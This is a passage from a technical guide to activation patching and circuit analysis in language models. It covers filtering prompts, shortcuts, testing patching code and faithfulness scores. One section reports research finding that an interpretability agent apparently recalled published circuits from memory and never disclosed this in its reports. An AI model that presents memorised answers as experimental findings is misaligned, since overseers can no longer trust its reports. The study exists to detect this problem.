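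share of right answers that are lucky = c(1 − a) / (a(1 − c))

For a choice between two answers, c is 0.5. If the model gets 98% of prompts right, about 2% of its right answers are lucky. That share rises to 11% at 90% accuracy, 30% at 77% and 75% at 57%. These accuracies are the ends of the ranges that Mack and colleagues report. If their filter compared only two answers, as their measure of success did, between 30% and 75% of the greater-than pairs they kept could have been lucky.

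A "guess" here means that something unrelated to the task, such as a slight preference for one name, happened to favour the right answer, not that the model chose at random. Real prompts don't divide neatly into ones where the model does the task and ones where it guesses. The formula is a rough guide to when a filtered set needs more checking.

Filtering can even make a model that can't do the task look competent. Suppose its LDs are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only the prompts with positive LDs leaves half of them, with an accuracy of 100% and a mean LD of about 1.6, at which the right answer is about five times as likely as the wrong one. Both results come entirely from the filtering. The 50% retention rate is the only sign of this, so a paper that reports a baseline after filtering should also report how many prompts the filter removed.

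If the corrupted prompt has its own right answer, it helps to filter on that prompt as well. This removes every pair from a model that always prefers Mary, but not the pairs a model gets right by luck. In the random example, if the logit differences on the two prompts are unrelated, a quarter of the pairs pass both checks, and their mean gap is about 3.2. That is nearly half the gap of about 7 that GPT-2 small has on IOI, even though the random model has no ability at the task.

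Mack and colleagues checked the model's answers only on the source prompt, so some of the failed edits may be due to the model's mistakes on the target prompt. The corrupted multiple-choice questions in MIB can cause the same problem.

The best way to remove the effect of luck is to select prompts with one wording and measure the baseline with another. In the random example, if the new wording gives unrelated LDs, the mean would fall from 1.6 to about 0. If the model really does the task on the selected prompts, most of the LD should remain. The researcher can then run the patching experiment on the reworded prompts instead of the ones that happened to pass the test.

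### What the remaining prompts represent

Filtering limits the experiment to prompts the model answers correctly, which may differ from the rest in ways that matter. If a filter keeps 60% of the prompts and a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on 90% of those, the researcher has shown that the circuit works on 54% of the original set, but could easily overstate this by writing that it explains 90% of the task.

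The prompt set may be narrow even before filtering. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically find and analyse circuits using one narrowly defined prompt format, so it is unclear how well the circuits generalise to other formats. If filtering leaves mostly prompts from one or two templates, the result applies to an even narrower range of prompts.

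Filtering also complicates comparisons between models. If the prompts are filtered separately for each model, the stronger model's set will include difficult prompts that the weaker model gets wrong, and a difference between their circuits may only reflect the difference in prompts. Using only the prompts that both models answer correctly avoids this, but it leaves a smaller and probably easier set.

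Patching can work without a correctness filter. Zhang and Nanda patched a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The researchers who first studied this model reported an accuracy of 56% and a mean logit difference of only 0.5. Zhang and Nanda used 200 prompts and mention no correctness filter. With all six combinations of two corruption methods and three metrics, they found the same two attention heads, which the original study had found to copy the argument's name. The other heads they detected varied between combinations.

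A result from one small model doesn't show that filters are unnecessary, but it suggests running the sweep on all the prompts as well as the filtered ones. If the same components stand out in both, the filter made little difference. If they don't, a separate sweep on the prompts the model gets wrong may show why.

### What the wrong answers can explain

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied a task that GPT-2 Medium gets wrong about half the time. After a solved example, each Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one of them. On 1,000 prompts, the model always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. By the formula above, half of its right answers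 could have been lucky guesses, which filtering would not have removed.

Merullo and colleagues kept the errors and tried to explain them by comparing the task with IOI, where the same model always ranked the right name above the wrong one. In IOI, some heads detect that John appears twice. Inhibition heads then stop later heads, called mover heads, from attending to John, so the mover heads copy Mary to the output. The colour task uses mostly the same heads, with 25 of the 32 most important ones shared with IOI.

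The inhibition heads aren't among the shared heads. They are active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example instead of concentrating on the wrong colours. Replacing their activations with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%, which suggests that they slightly hindered performance.

To test this explanation, Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours. They did the same to a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

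| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four heads | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes. However, the researchers had to know which colours were wrong in order to direct the heads to them, so 93.7% doesn't measure what the model can do without help. The improvement from the negative mover head is also unsurprising, because that head only lowers the logits of the wrong answers.

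The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they work mainly through other heads. Intervening on them, without directly editing the mover heads, reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, as the IOI circuit predicts. Merullo and colleagues did filter for this one measurement, using only the 496 prompts that the model had originally answered correctly. If they had filtered at the start, they would have had no errors to explain and less reason to look at the inhibition heads.

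### Right answers from different processes

Even when the model reliably gives the right answer, it may not use the process under study. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model could complete this with "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. They developed a method called PRISM for building datasets that separate such cases, using three criteria:

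- Fact completion: the prompt states an incomplete fact, and the prediction is the right type of thing, such as a place. Predictions like "the" don't count.
- Confidence: the same prediction is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. A prediction that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess.
- No dependence on heuristics: the model has probably memorised the fact, and there is no sign of a superficial cue. As a proxy for memorisation, they used views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000.

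They looked for three kinds of cue. Lexical overlap means that the answer appears in the subject, as when GPT-2 XL predicts that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell". To test for name bias, they prompted the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:" (or "city:") and checked whether the original answer was among its top ten predictions. To test for prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a generic word, as in "He was born in", and made the same check.

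The criteria define four scenarios. These are examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Criteria met | Prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Not a fact completion | "Benjamin later joined a number of" | other |
| Guesswork | Fact completion only | "Joseph Clay was originally from" | Ohio |
| Heuristics recall | Fact completion and confidence | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" | Japan |
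| Exact fact recall | All three | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | Singapore |

For the heuristics scenario, Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects, such as Hirashima Hideyoshi, because a model can't have memorised facts about them. For exact recall, which used real subjects such as Joseph Clay, who was from Philadelphia, they also required the prediction to be correct. They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because each model has memorised different facts and has different biases.

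They then repeated the noise experiment of Meng and colleagues on 1,000 samples from each scenario. They normalised the effects, using the prediction's probability instead of the LD, and capped them at −1 and 1 to limit the effect of small denominators. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Samples | Where restoring activations mattered most |
|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Late layers at the last token of the prompt |
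| Guesswork | Late layers at the last token of the prompt |
| Heuristics recall | No single position, though the end of the subject mattered more than in generic text |
| Exact fact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject |
| Mixture of the three factual scenarios | Middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject |

The two Llama models led to the same conclusions. Of the three sample types, only exact recall produced the classic middle-layer peak by itself. The average over a mixture of 330 exact-recall samples, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses also showed the peak, even though 67% of the samples came from the two types that didn't produce it by themselves.

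For example, if exact recall accounts for 33% of the prompts, and restoring an activation recovers 45% of the lost probability in those cases and 5% in the others, the average is 0.33 × 45 + 0.67 × 5 ≈ 18%. That activation may still be the brightest cell on the heatmap, although 18% doesn't describe either group. A histogram of the effect on individual prompts would show the two groups.

Saynova and colleagues also separated the scenarios with a different method, blocking attention from the last token to the subject. This lowered the prediction's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, but barely lowered it for heuristics recall.

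But the patching results are not yet a reliable way to sort individual prompts. A small classifier trained on the patching effects identified the scenario correctly for 73% of GPT-2 XL samples, compared with 25% for guessing. It labelled 52 of the 250 exact-recall samples in its test set as heuristic.

### What PRISM says about the original result

PRISM supports Meng and colleagues' hypothesis about exact recall, since the peak appeared most clearly there, but applying the hypothesis to every fact the model completes correctly is a problem. Saynova and colleagues say that reproducing the peak with a mixture doesn't prove that the original data were a mixture.

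Many of the samples in the mixture would have failed a correctness filter, because some are wrong guesses and others are about invented people, who have no real citizenship. The mixture therefore shows that an average can hide different processes, but not how often this happens among correct answers.

Some of the differences between scenarios could also reflect how probable the predictions were, not only the process behind them. The main results use the highest-probability samples in each scenario, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with low-probability samples, activations at the last token mattered more. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL is also less varied than its size suggests, because its 1,322 samples are paraphrases of only 191 facts.

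The size of the peak depends on the type of corruption. PRISM kept the settings of the original study, including the noise. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise, the peak in GPT-2 XL was much weaker; noise gave values two to five times as high. PRISM does not show whether the scenarios would differ in the same way with swapped subjects.

Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found a possible shortcut for 510 of them: 335 with prompt bias, 155 with name bias and 20 with both. The table below groups the facts by possible shortcut and number of page views. Its last two rows are calculated from the paper's other counts.

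| Group | Facts |
|---|---|
| Possible shortcut, popular subject | 338 |
| Possible shortcut, less popular subject | 172 |
| No shortcut found, popular subject | 478 |
| No shortcut found, less popular subject | 193 |
| No shortcut found, apparently no usable view count | 28 |

Only the 478 facts in the third row, about 40% of the total, look like exact recall. But the 510 flagged facts aren't all heuristic, because the filters show only that the model had a shortcut available. A model that can recall a famous Italian's citizenship may also associate the name with Italy, and the name filter would flag that fact. The name filter flagged most of the 205 facts about people that it could check.

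The filters also miss shortcuts. GPT-2 XL can't recall facts about invented subjects, but the filters found no cue in 1,771 of its confident predictions about them. For example, it associated the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because she shares the real philosopher's surname. Even some of the 478 could be guesses, because the confidence test needs several wordings of each fact and CounterFact has only one. The dataset is therefore probably mixed, but we can't tell the proportions from these counts.

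Eight of the 1,209 prompts contain the word "not", including "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the". GPT-2 XL continues with "French", which matches the listed answer, so the filter keeps a false statement as a known fact. Reading a few dozen of the surviving prompts would probably reveal problems like this.

Corrupting the prompt can also reveal shortcuts. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, and 18 of these had prompt bias. In another 37, the noise lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. One of these prompts says that someone plays "the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" whoever the subject is. A researcher who has already run the corrupted prompts can find such cases without further runs by listing the prompts with the smallest gaps between the clean and corrupted probabilities.

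### Controls for shortcuts

Testing a model on paraphrases mainly detects guesses. If a model guesses between two answers, its chance of being right on all five of five unrelated wordings is about 3%. Real paraphrases share words, so more guesses than that will pass. Shortcuts usually pass too, since a model can infer Japan from a Japanese-sounding name however the prompt is worded. Saynova and colleagues used manual inspection to set the numbers of paraphrases they required. They expected small changes to these numbers to make little difference but report no test of this.

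To detect shortcuts, the researcher can change or remove the information that the model is supposed to use. For a fact about a person, this means replacing the name with "He" or "She", or with an invented name of similar origin. If the answer stays the same, the original prompt contains a cue that is enough to produce it. An invented name may belong to a real person, so Saynova and colleagues searched Wikidata, a large database of facts, for exact matches.

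This control can't settle cases like Astrid Lindgren, where an invented Swedish name would also lead to "Sweden", because the model may have learned both the fact and the shortcut. A better test is a prompt where the two give different answers. The novelist Kazuo Ishiguro is a British citizen with a Japanese name, so a model that relies on names should answer "Japan". A model that answers "the United Kingdom" has used something else, most likely the fact.

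These are the results to expect for a prompt about someone's citizenship, if the model relies on only one process:

| Process | Other wordings | Invented name of similar origin | "He" or "She" | Name that suggests the wrong country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Same answer | Answer changes | Answer changes | Right |
| Name bias | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes | Wrong |
| Prompt bias | Depends on the wording | Same answer | Same answer | Usually wrong |
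| Guesswork | Answer often changes | Answer often changes | Answer often changes | Unpredictable |

For tasks where the answer appears in the prompt, the researcher can swap the order of the options and keep an item only if the model is right in every order. For patching, Merullo and colleagues varied their prompts by keeping the same three objects and changing only the question. The same prompts could also serve as a filter. A model that always names the first colour, or always picks blue, would be right on only one of the three questions. A model that guesses independently on each question would get all three right about 4% of the time, compared with 33% for a single question.

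IOI also needs prompts for which different rules give different answers. In the usual sentence, "choose the person who isn't giving the drink" and "choose the name that appears less often" both lead to Mary. In "Mary was tired and Mary was thirsty. When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is still the sensible answer, but the second rule leads to John because his name appears twice and hers three times. This matters for interpreting the circuit because its heads respond to repeated names. A model could get every standard IOI sentence right by using a rule about repetition, without understanding who gives what to whom.

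A model may fail a conflict prompt even if it has the intended rule, because the shortcut may have been stronger. Passing doesn't prove that it uses the rule on ordinary prompts. For example, Ishiguro's citizenship may be unusually easy to recall because articles about him often mention it. It is therefore worth patching the conflict prompts separately to check whether the same components matter there as on the ordinary ones.

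A shortcut is a problem only if the researcher claims to be studying something else. In the pronoun task of Mack and colleagues, the "right" answer after "The nurse said that" is the stereotypical one, so the association between jobs and gender is the behaviour being studied. Similarly, researchers could use the heuristic prompts that a study of factual recall removes to study how a model infers nationality from a name. Kept as a separate group, these prompts are also a comparison for the recall experiment. If a component matters just as much for invented people as for real ones, it probably isn't retrieving facts about the real ones.

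## How do you test the patching code itself?

The tests so far run the model without an intervention, so they can't detect a mistake in the code that saves and replaces activations. If the script writes to the wrong place, the heatmap shows the results of a different experiment than the researcher intended.

### What changed in transformers 4.54

The best-documented case is the change mentioned in the first section, when Llama and Qwen layers began returning a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple. The expression `output[0]` used to select the activations for the whole batch but now selects only the first prompt's. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't list or count them.

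Suppose a script patches position 9 in Llama-3.1 8B, which has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream at each position:

`output[0][:, 9] = clean[:, 9]`

Here `clean` is the `output[0]` that the script saved from the clean run, and the colon selects everything along one dimension.

| Expression | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | All prompts × positions × 4,096 numbers | First prompt only: positions × 4,096 numbers |
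| `output[0][:, 9]` | All 4,096 numbers at position 9, in every prompt | Number 9 of the 4,096, at every position of the first prompt |

The new format therefore changes one number at each position of the first prompt and leaves the other prompts unchanged. Python raises no error, because the two sides of the assignment have the same shape and 9 is a valid index in either dimension. Changing one number in 4,096 usually has little effect, so most of the heatmap would be close to 0. The researcher might conclude that no single position carries the information.

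A script that patches all positions at once, with `output[0][:] = clean`, has a different bug. It patches the first prompt correctly but skips the rest. If ten prompts should each score 1, the average will be 0.1. The script works on a batch of one, so testing it on a single prompt would not reveal the bug.

Some scripts fail with an error. For example, `(patched,) + output[1:]` fails when `output` is a tensor, because Python can't add a tuple to a tensor.

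The release notes would not have helped much. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes, none of which concerns what a layer returns. The notes do describe a clean-up of the code that handles optional outputs such as attention weights. That clean-up probably caused the change, since a layer needs a tuple only if it returns something besides the activations.

### What nnterp checks when it loads a model

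Dumas reports that nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the day of the release. The library runs them every time it loads a model. They check that each module's output has the expected shape, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. The shape test is enough to catch the 4.54 fault, because it requires three dimensions (prompts, positions and the numbers in each vector) and `output[0]` now has two.

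nnterp also gives researchers a way to avoid the problem. Its `layers_output[i]` reads or replaces the activations of layer i whether the original code returns a tuple or a tensor.

Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain, especially in the code that reads attention probabilities. That code depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's implementation, and a new release can change those names. nnterp's documentation, *Model Validation & Testing*, adds that a model might transform the attention probabilities after nnterp reads them but before using them, and that loading a model with `allow_dispatch=False`, which delays loading the weights, skips some of the tests. If nobody has tested nnterp with the installed versions of transformers and NNsight, it warns the user, who can then run the tests by hand.

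A shape test can miss a wrong activation, because an attention layer's output, an MLP's output and the residual stream all have the same shape. A test that an intervention changes the output can pass even if the intervention is in the wrong layer. These tests also check only the library, not the researcher's script, which may use the wrong position or the wrong saved run.

### Tests with exact answers

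A transformer's structure determines the results of some patches, whatever the model has learned. Researchers can test their patching code by checking that it produces these results. The results also hold for a network with random weights, so a tiny untrained model is enough for a first test.

A **self-patch** replaces an activation with the value saved from the same run, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the script may have saved the value at one layer and written it at another, converted it to a lower precision, or split the attention heads differently when reading and writing. Dropout or a leftover hook can also cause a change.

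A self-patch can't detect a script that writes nothing, because the output stays the same either way. It also misses the 4.54 fault, in which the script reads the wrong slice and writes it back to the same place, so no values change.

A **full patch** replaces the whole residual stream after one layer, at every position, with the one from the source run. Every later layer then gets the same input as in the source run, so the logits should match that run's at every position. If they match the destination run's instead, the script either didn't write the patch or took the activations from the wrong run.

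The test should use several prompts in a batch and the same function as the real sweep. If the function patches one position at a time, the test can call it for all positions at once. In the 4.54 example with 15 positions, the test would copy 15 of the 4,096 numbers in the first prompt, and the logits would be far from those of the source run.

The two prompts must have the same length and padding. Later layers must also get all their information from the residual stream. If an architecture passes keys and values directly from an early layer to later ones, the script has to patch those too.

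The second subject is the only token that differs between the two prompts, so patching it alone before the first layer should reproduce the source run exactly. Patching it after the first layer generally won't, because attention has already copied information about the old name to later positions. The test can therefore reveal a mislabelled layer. If a script's "layer 0 input" is really the output of layer 0, the result will be close to the source run but not equal to it.

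If the two prompts first differ at the second subject and the model attends only backwards, patching any earlier position, in any layer, should have no effect. An effect at the comma just before the second subject suggests that the position labels are off by one, perhaps because only part of the script counts the beginning-of-sequence token. Effects throughout the first half of the sentence suggest that the script has mispaired the prompts and is patching from one with different names.

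A **reversal test** produces the same mixture of activations in two ways. The first is to patch the residual stream at some positions from the clean run into the corrupted run. The second is to patch all the other positions at the same layer from the corrupted run into the clean run. Both leave clean activations at the chosen positions and corrupted ones elsewhere, so the logits should be equal. For example, if denoising the second subject gives a logit difference of 1.5, noising everything except the second subject at the same layer must also give 1.5. When every position is patched, the result should match the clean run's logits in the first direction and the corrupted run's in the reverse direction. The test catches a function that always uses the clean activations, whichever direction the researcher asks for.

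This equality need not hold when you noise and denoise the same single component. As the AND and OR gates in the first section show, a component can matter in one direction and not in the other.

The tests cover different faults:

| Fault | Self-patch | Full patch | Changed token only | Before the first difference | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script writes nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
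| Script patches only the first prompt in the batch | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Script saves at one layer and writes at the next | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Script always uses the clean activations | Passes on the clean prompt | Passes from clean to corrupted | Passes from clean to corrupted | Passes | Fails |
| Layer labels off by one | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
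| Position labels off by one | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends on the direction | Passes |

The comparison should use all the logits, not just the normalised score, because that score can hide an error that affects both answers equally. Differences should be no larger than the rounding errors discussed earlier. A self-patch often matches the unpatched run to the last digit because the computer repeats the same arithmetic.

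Attention heads need further testing, because a script can pass all the tests above and still mislabel them. Patching all the heads in a layer at once should give the same result as patching the attention layer's whole output. This catches a missing head but not two swapped heads, so each head should also be patched alone. The change in that head's output, multiplied by the head's part of the layer's output matrix, should equal the change in the attention layer's output.

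### A network small enough to check by hand

The structural tests show that the script patches correctly, but not that the whole experiment finds the right components. Testing the whole experiment requires a positive control, an experiment whose correct result is known beforehand.

The simplest control is a network with weights set by hand. This one computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1:

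h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs (0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. For (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. The results of patching from (1, 1) into (0, 1) are easy to work out:

| Patched neurons | Output | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 2 − 0 = 2 | −1 |
| h₂ | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 |

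Each run has four possible inputs, and there are four ways to choose which neurons to patch, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patched runs cover every case. The researcher can calculate all 64 outputs separately and compare them with the script's. The table also shows that a correct patch can have an effect well outside the range from 0 to 1.

In this network, both neurons are necessary. If the weights come from training instead, there may be no single correct circuit to find. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons has only 16 subsets of hidden neurons to test, but several may compute XOR correctly in isolation. Testing all 16 would identify the subsets that work, but not which one the full network relies on.

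### Transformers with built-in circuits

A two-neuron network has no attention heads or token positions, so it can't test the code that patches them in a transformer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a short program that the tool Tracr can compile into transformer weights. The remaining one uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

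Tracr's transformers implement their programs by construction, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method could work on them and fail on an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. During training, they patched a variable in the program and the matching component in the transformer, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

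The training never patches the components outside the intended circuit, so patching them can still change the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the transformer has three components that add 3x + 2, x and −x to the output. The last two cancel, so the answer is always right. For x = 1 it is 5. Patching the first component from a run with x = 4 gives 14, as it should. But patching the second component from the same run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when it should leave the output at 5.

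To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues also patched the components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of patch gave the expected result on every validation example.

For any pair of inputs and any component in the circuit, the researcher can find out what the transformer should output after a patch by making the same intervention in the program. Patching a component outside the circuit should not change the output. If the patching script's results differ from these expected outputs, either the script is wrong or it maps components to the wrong names.

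The guarantee covers only patches between inputs from the task. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, so setting it to zero may change the answer even though patching doesn't. It may also behave differently on inputs from outside the task. You also can't use the IOI model to test whether a script identifies the right head, because the model has six layers of four heads and each part of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer.

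Ordinary patching is the best starting point because a faster method can introduce its own errors. Gupta and colleagues compared ways of finding circuits automatically and found that edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of each patch, performed poorly. A version with more accurate gradients did much better.

### What a correct replication looks like

Many researchers test their code by trying to reproduce a published circuit, usually the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. This is a more realistic control than InterpBench, but the expected result is less obvious because even a correct script will not find the whole circuit.

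Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output at all positions and looked for 13 heads from the circuit's main classes. With the logit difference as the measure, they detected about half of them:

| Class | Role | Heads | Detected with swapped names | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the right name to the output | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect the repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
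| Induction heads | Also help to detect the repeated name | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inhibition heads | Stop name movers attending to the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the right name | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 7 | 8 |

A researcher who finds only one of the three name movers might therefore spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit takes extensive manual inspection and path patching, which changes only the information that travels along a chosen connection. Their two-standard-deviation rule may also exclude weaker heads, because a few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation.

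The absence of false detections is more informative than the misses. All seven heads that Zhang and Nanda detected belong to the published circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. The chance that seven randomly chosen heads would all belong to it is about three in a million. If a replication under the same conditions detects several heads outside the circuit, the script probably has a fault.

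The test conditions have to match those of the published result. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and measured probability instead of the logit difference, they found none of the name movers. The noise also made head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) appear to hurt performance, although other evidence suggests that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. They suspect that noise disrupts the head because the head reads the altered encoding directly. Someone who used noise but expected the results for swapped names would mistake a real difference between the methods for a bug in the code.

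Comparing individual heads and their roles is also important, because just counting how many are in the circuit can miss swapped indices. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a script can swap the layer and head numbers without causing an error. The three name movers, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, would then appear as 9.9, 6.9 and 0.10. All of these are in the published circuit, but 6.9 is an induction head and 0.10 detects duplicates. Checking the inhibition heads would reveal the mistake, because 8.10, for example, would appear as 10.8, which isn't in the circuit.

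You can also check attention weights. Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers' attention weight on the right name averaged 0.58 over 500 clean prompts. When the names were swapped, the pattern was the same except that the names exchanged roles.

### When the researcher already knows the answer

Replication is a useful control only if a broken script would produce the wrong result. This is doubtful when whoever interprets the output already knows what it should be. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an AI agent that plans and runs its own interpretability experiments.

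The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. For six published circuits, it was given the list of components and 20 prompts, and its task was to work out what each component does. It could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and project intermediate activations into the vocabulary, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared the agent's explanations with those in the original papers. Agreement was fairly high but not perfect.

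When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The agent's reports gave little indication of this, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes.

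To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

With α at 0 the agent saw the real results, and at 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. At lower values, the agent may have recognised the pattern through the noise or filled in the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

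The second explanation is the dangerous one for someone testing patching code. A moderately faulty script could distort the measured effects, and an agent that remembers the circuit could still report the right heads. A person who knows that head 9.9 should stand out may likewise keep adjusting the threshold or rewriting the script until it does, and then stop looking for faults.

A correct script could disagree with a published result because the result itself may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

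One precaution is to write down the expected numbers and the detection rule before running the script, then compare the raw effects with them automatically. Another is to disguise the answer by reordering the heads' weights within each layer. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so this leaves GPT-2 small's output unchanged, but it might move name mover 9.9 to 9.2, in which case anyone who still reports 9.9 is relying on memory. In models where several heads share keys and values, the reordering has to keep those groups together.

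Shuffling doesn't hide which layer a head is in, so an AI that has memorised the circuit could still make a good guess. A newly trained InterpBench model avoids this because the training method assigns most of the programs' heads at random within their layers, so only the person who trained the model knows which heads the script should find. An AI could have seen the published models' labels in training, but a new model usually takes only one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

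## Against which baselines should a circuit's score be read?

A circuit's faithfulness score places its behaviour on a scale between the full model's behaviour and the model's behaviour after the researcher has replaced or removed all its components. Moving either end of the scale changes the score, even if the circuit stays the same.

### The two end points

To measure faithfulness, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, lets the circuit compute normally and replaces the activations everywhere else, a procedure known as ablation. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues define the score as:

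faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference (LD), and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If the LD is 3.5 for the full model, −3.5 for the empty circuit and 2.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6.3 / 7 = 0.9. This is the same calculation as the normalised patching effect, applied to a whole circuit.

A circuit that contains the entire model always scores 1, so a score means little without the circuit's size. MIB therefore scores each discovery method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots faithfulness against size. It summarises the curve in two ways:

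- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant score of 1. Zero is best.

The CPR and the CMD differ when a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. The circuit's LD can then exceed the full model's, which raises the CPR but also moves the circuit further from the model it is supposed to explain. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.5. A method that matches the model at every size would also have a CPR of 1, but its CMD would be 0. Large circuits dominate both areas, because the steps from 20% to 50% and from 50% to 100% of the connections cover 80% of the range.

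### A faithful circuit in a model that can't do the task

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model, not with the right answers. The two invented models below each have a circuit that is 95% faithful. The accuracies are calculated assuming that the logit differences (LDs) are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2.

| | Full model LD | Empty circuit LD | Circuit LD | Faithfulness | Full model's pairwise accuracy |
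|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 3.5 | −3.5 | 3.15 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Model near chance | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 52% |

The circuit in the second row accurately reproduces the full model, but the full model's accuracy is close to chance. Readers can't tell this from the 0.95 alone, so a paper should also report the full model's accuracy on the same prompts.

A result in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) shows why readers need that number. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a program that finds circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections. The program's circuit for multiple-choice questions scored 0.93, but GPT-2 small was near chance on the multiple-choice colour questions in MIB. The prompts differ, so the MIB result doesn't give the model's accuracy on Khadka's questions, and Khadka's tables of tasks and results don't give it either. The known components used for comparison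 came from an earlier study of GPT-2's positional bias in multiple-choice questions, so the circuit may explain a preference for certain positions rather than an ability to answer. That would still be a legitimate finding if the researcher described it that way.

Before searching for a circuit, CircuitKIT checks any dataset that it imports automatically. It tests, among other things, whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the logit difference carries a usable signal, then grades the dataset green, yellow or red. The grade can help a researcher avoid a pointless search, but readers still need to know the model's accuracy.

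### Scores above 1 and below 0

Faithfulness can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose the full model has an LD of 3, the empty circuit has an LD of 0, and a circuit omits a head that lowers the right answer's logit by 1. The circuit's LD may then be 4, which gives a faithfulness of 1.33. This circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, but explains the model less well than a score of 1 would suggest.

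A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong answer more than the lower end point does. Seth and colleagues found two examples with CircuitKIT, which reports negative scores unless the user asks it to clip them.

In Llama-3.2-1B, one method produced a circuit of individual neurons and attention channels for indirect object identification (IOI). Replacing the rest of the model with corrupted activations gave the circuit a score of 0.89, but setting the rest to zero gave −0.35. The full model's logit difference was 1.69. The zero-ablated circuit's was −0.57, which means it assigned the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

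Their second example, a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a Qwen model, scored 0.85 with corrupted activations and −2.61 with zeros. The negative score means the isolated circuit was less inclined to refuse harmful requests than the full model was to refuse harmless ones. Clipping would have turned both negative scores into 0, making a reversal of the behaviour look like its absence.

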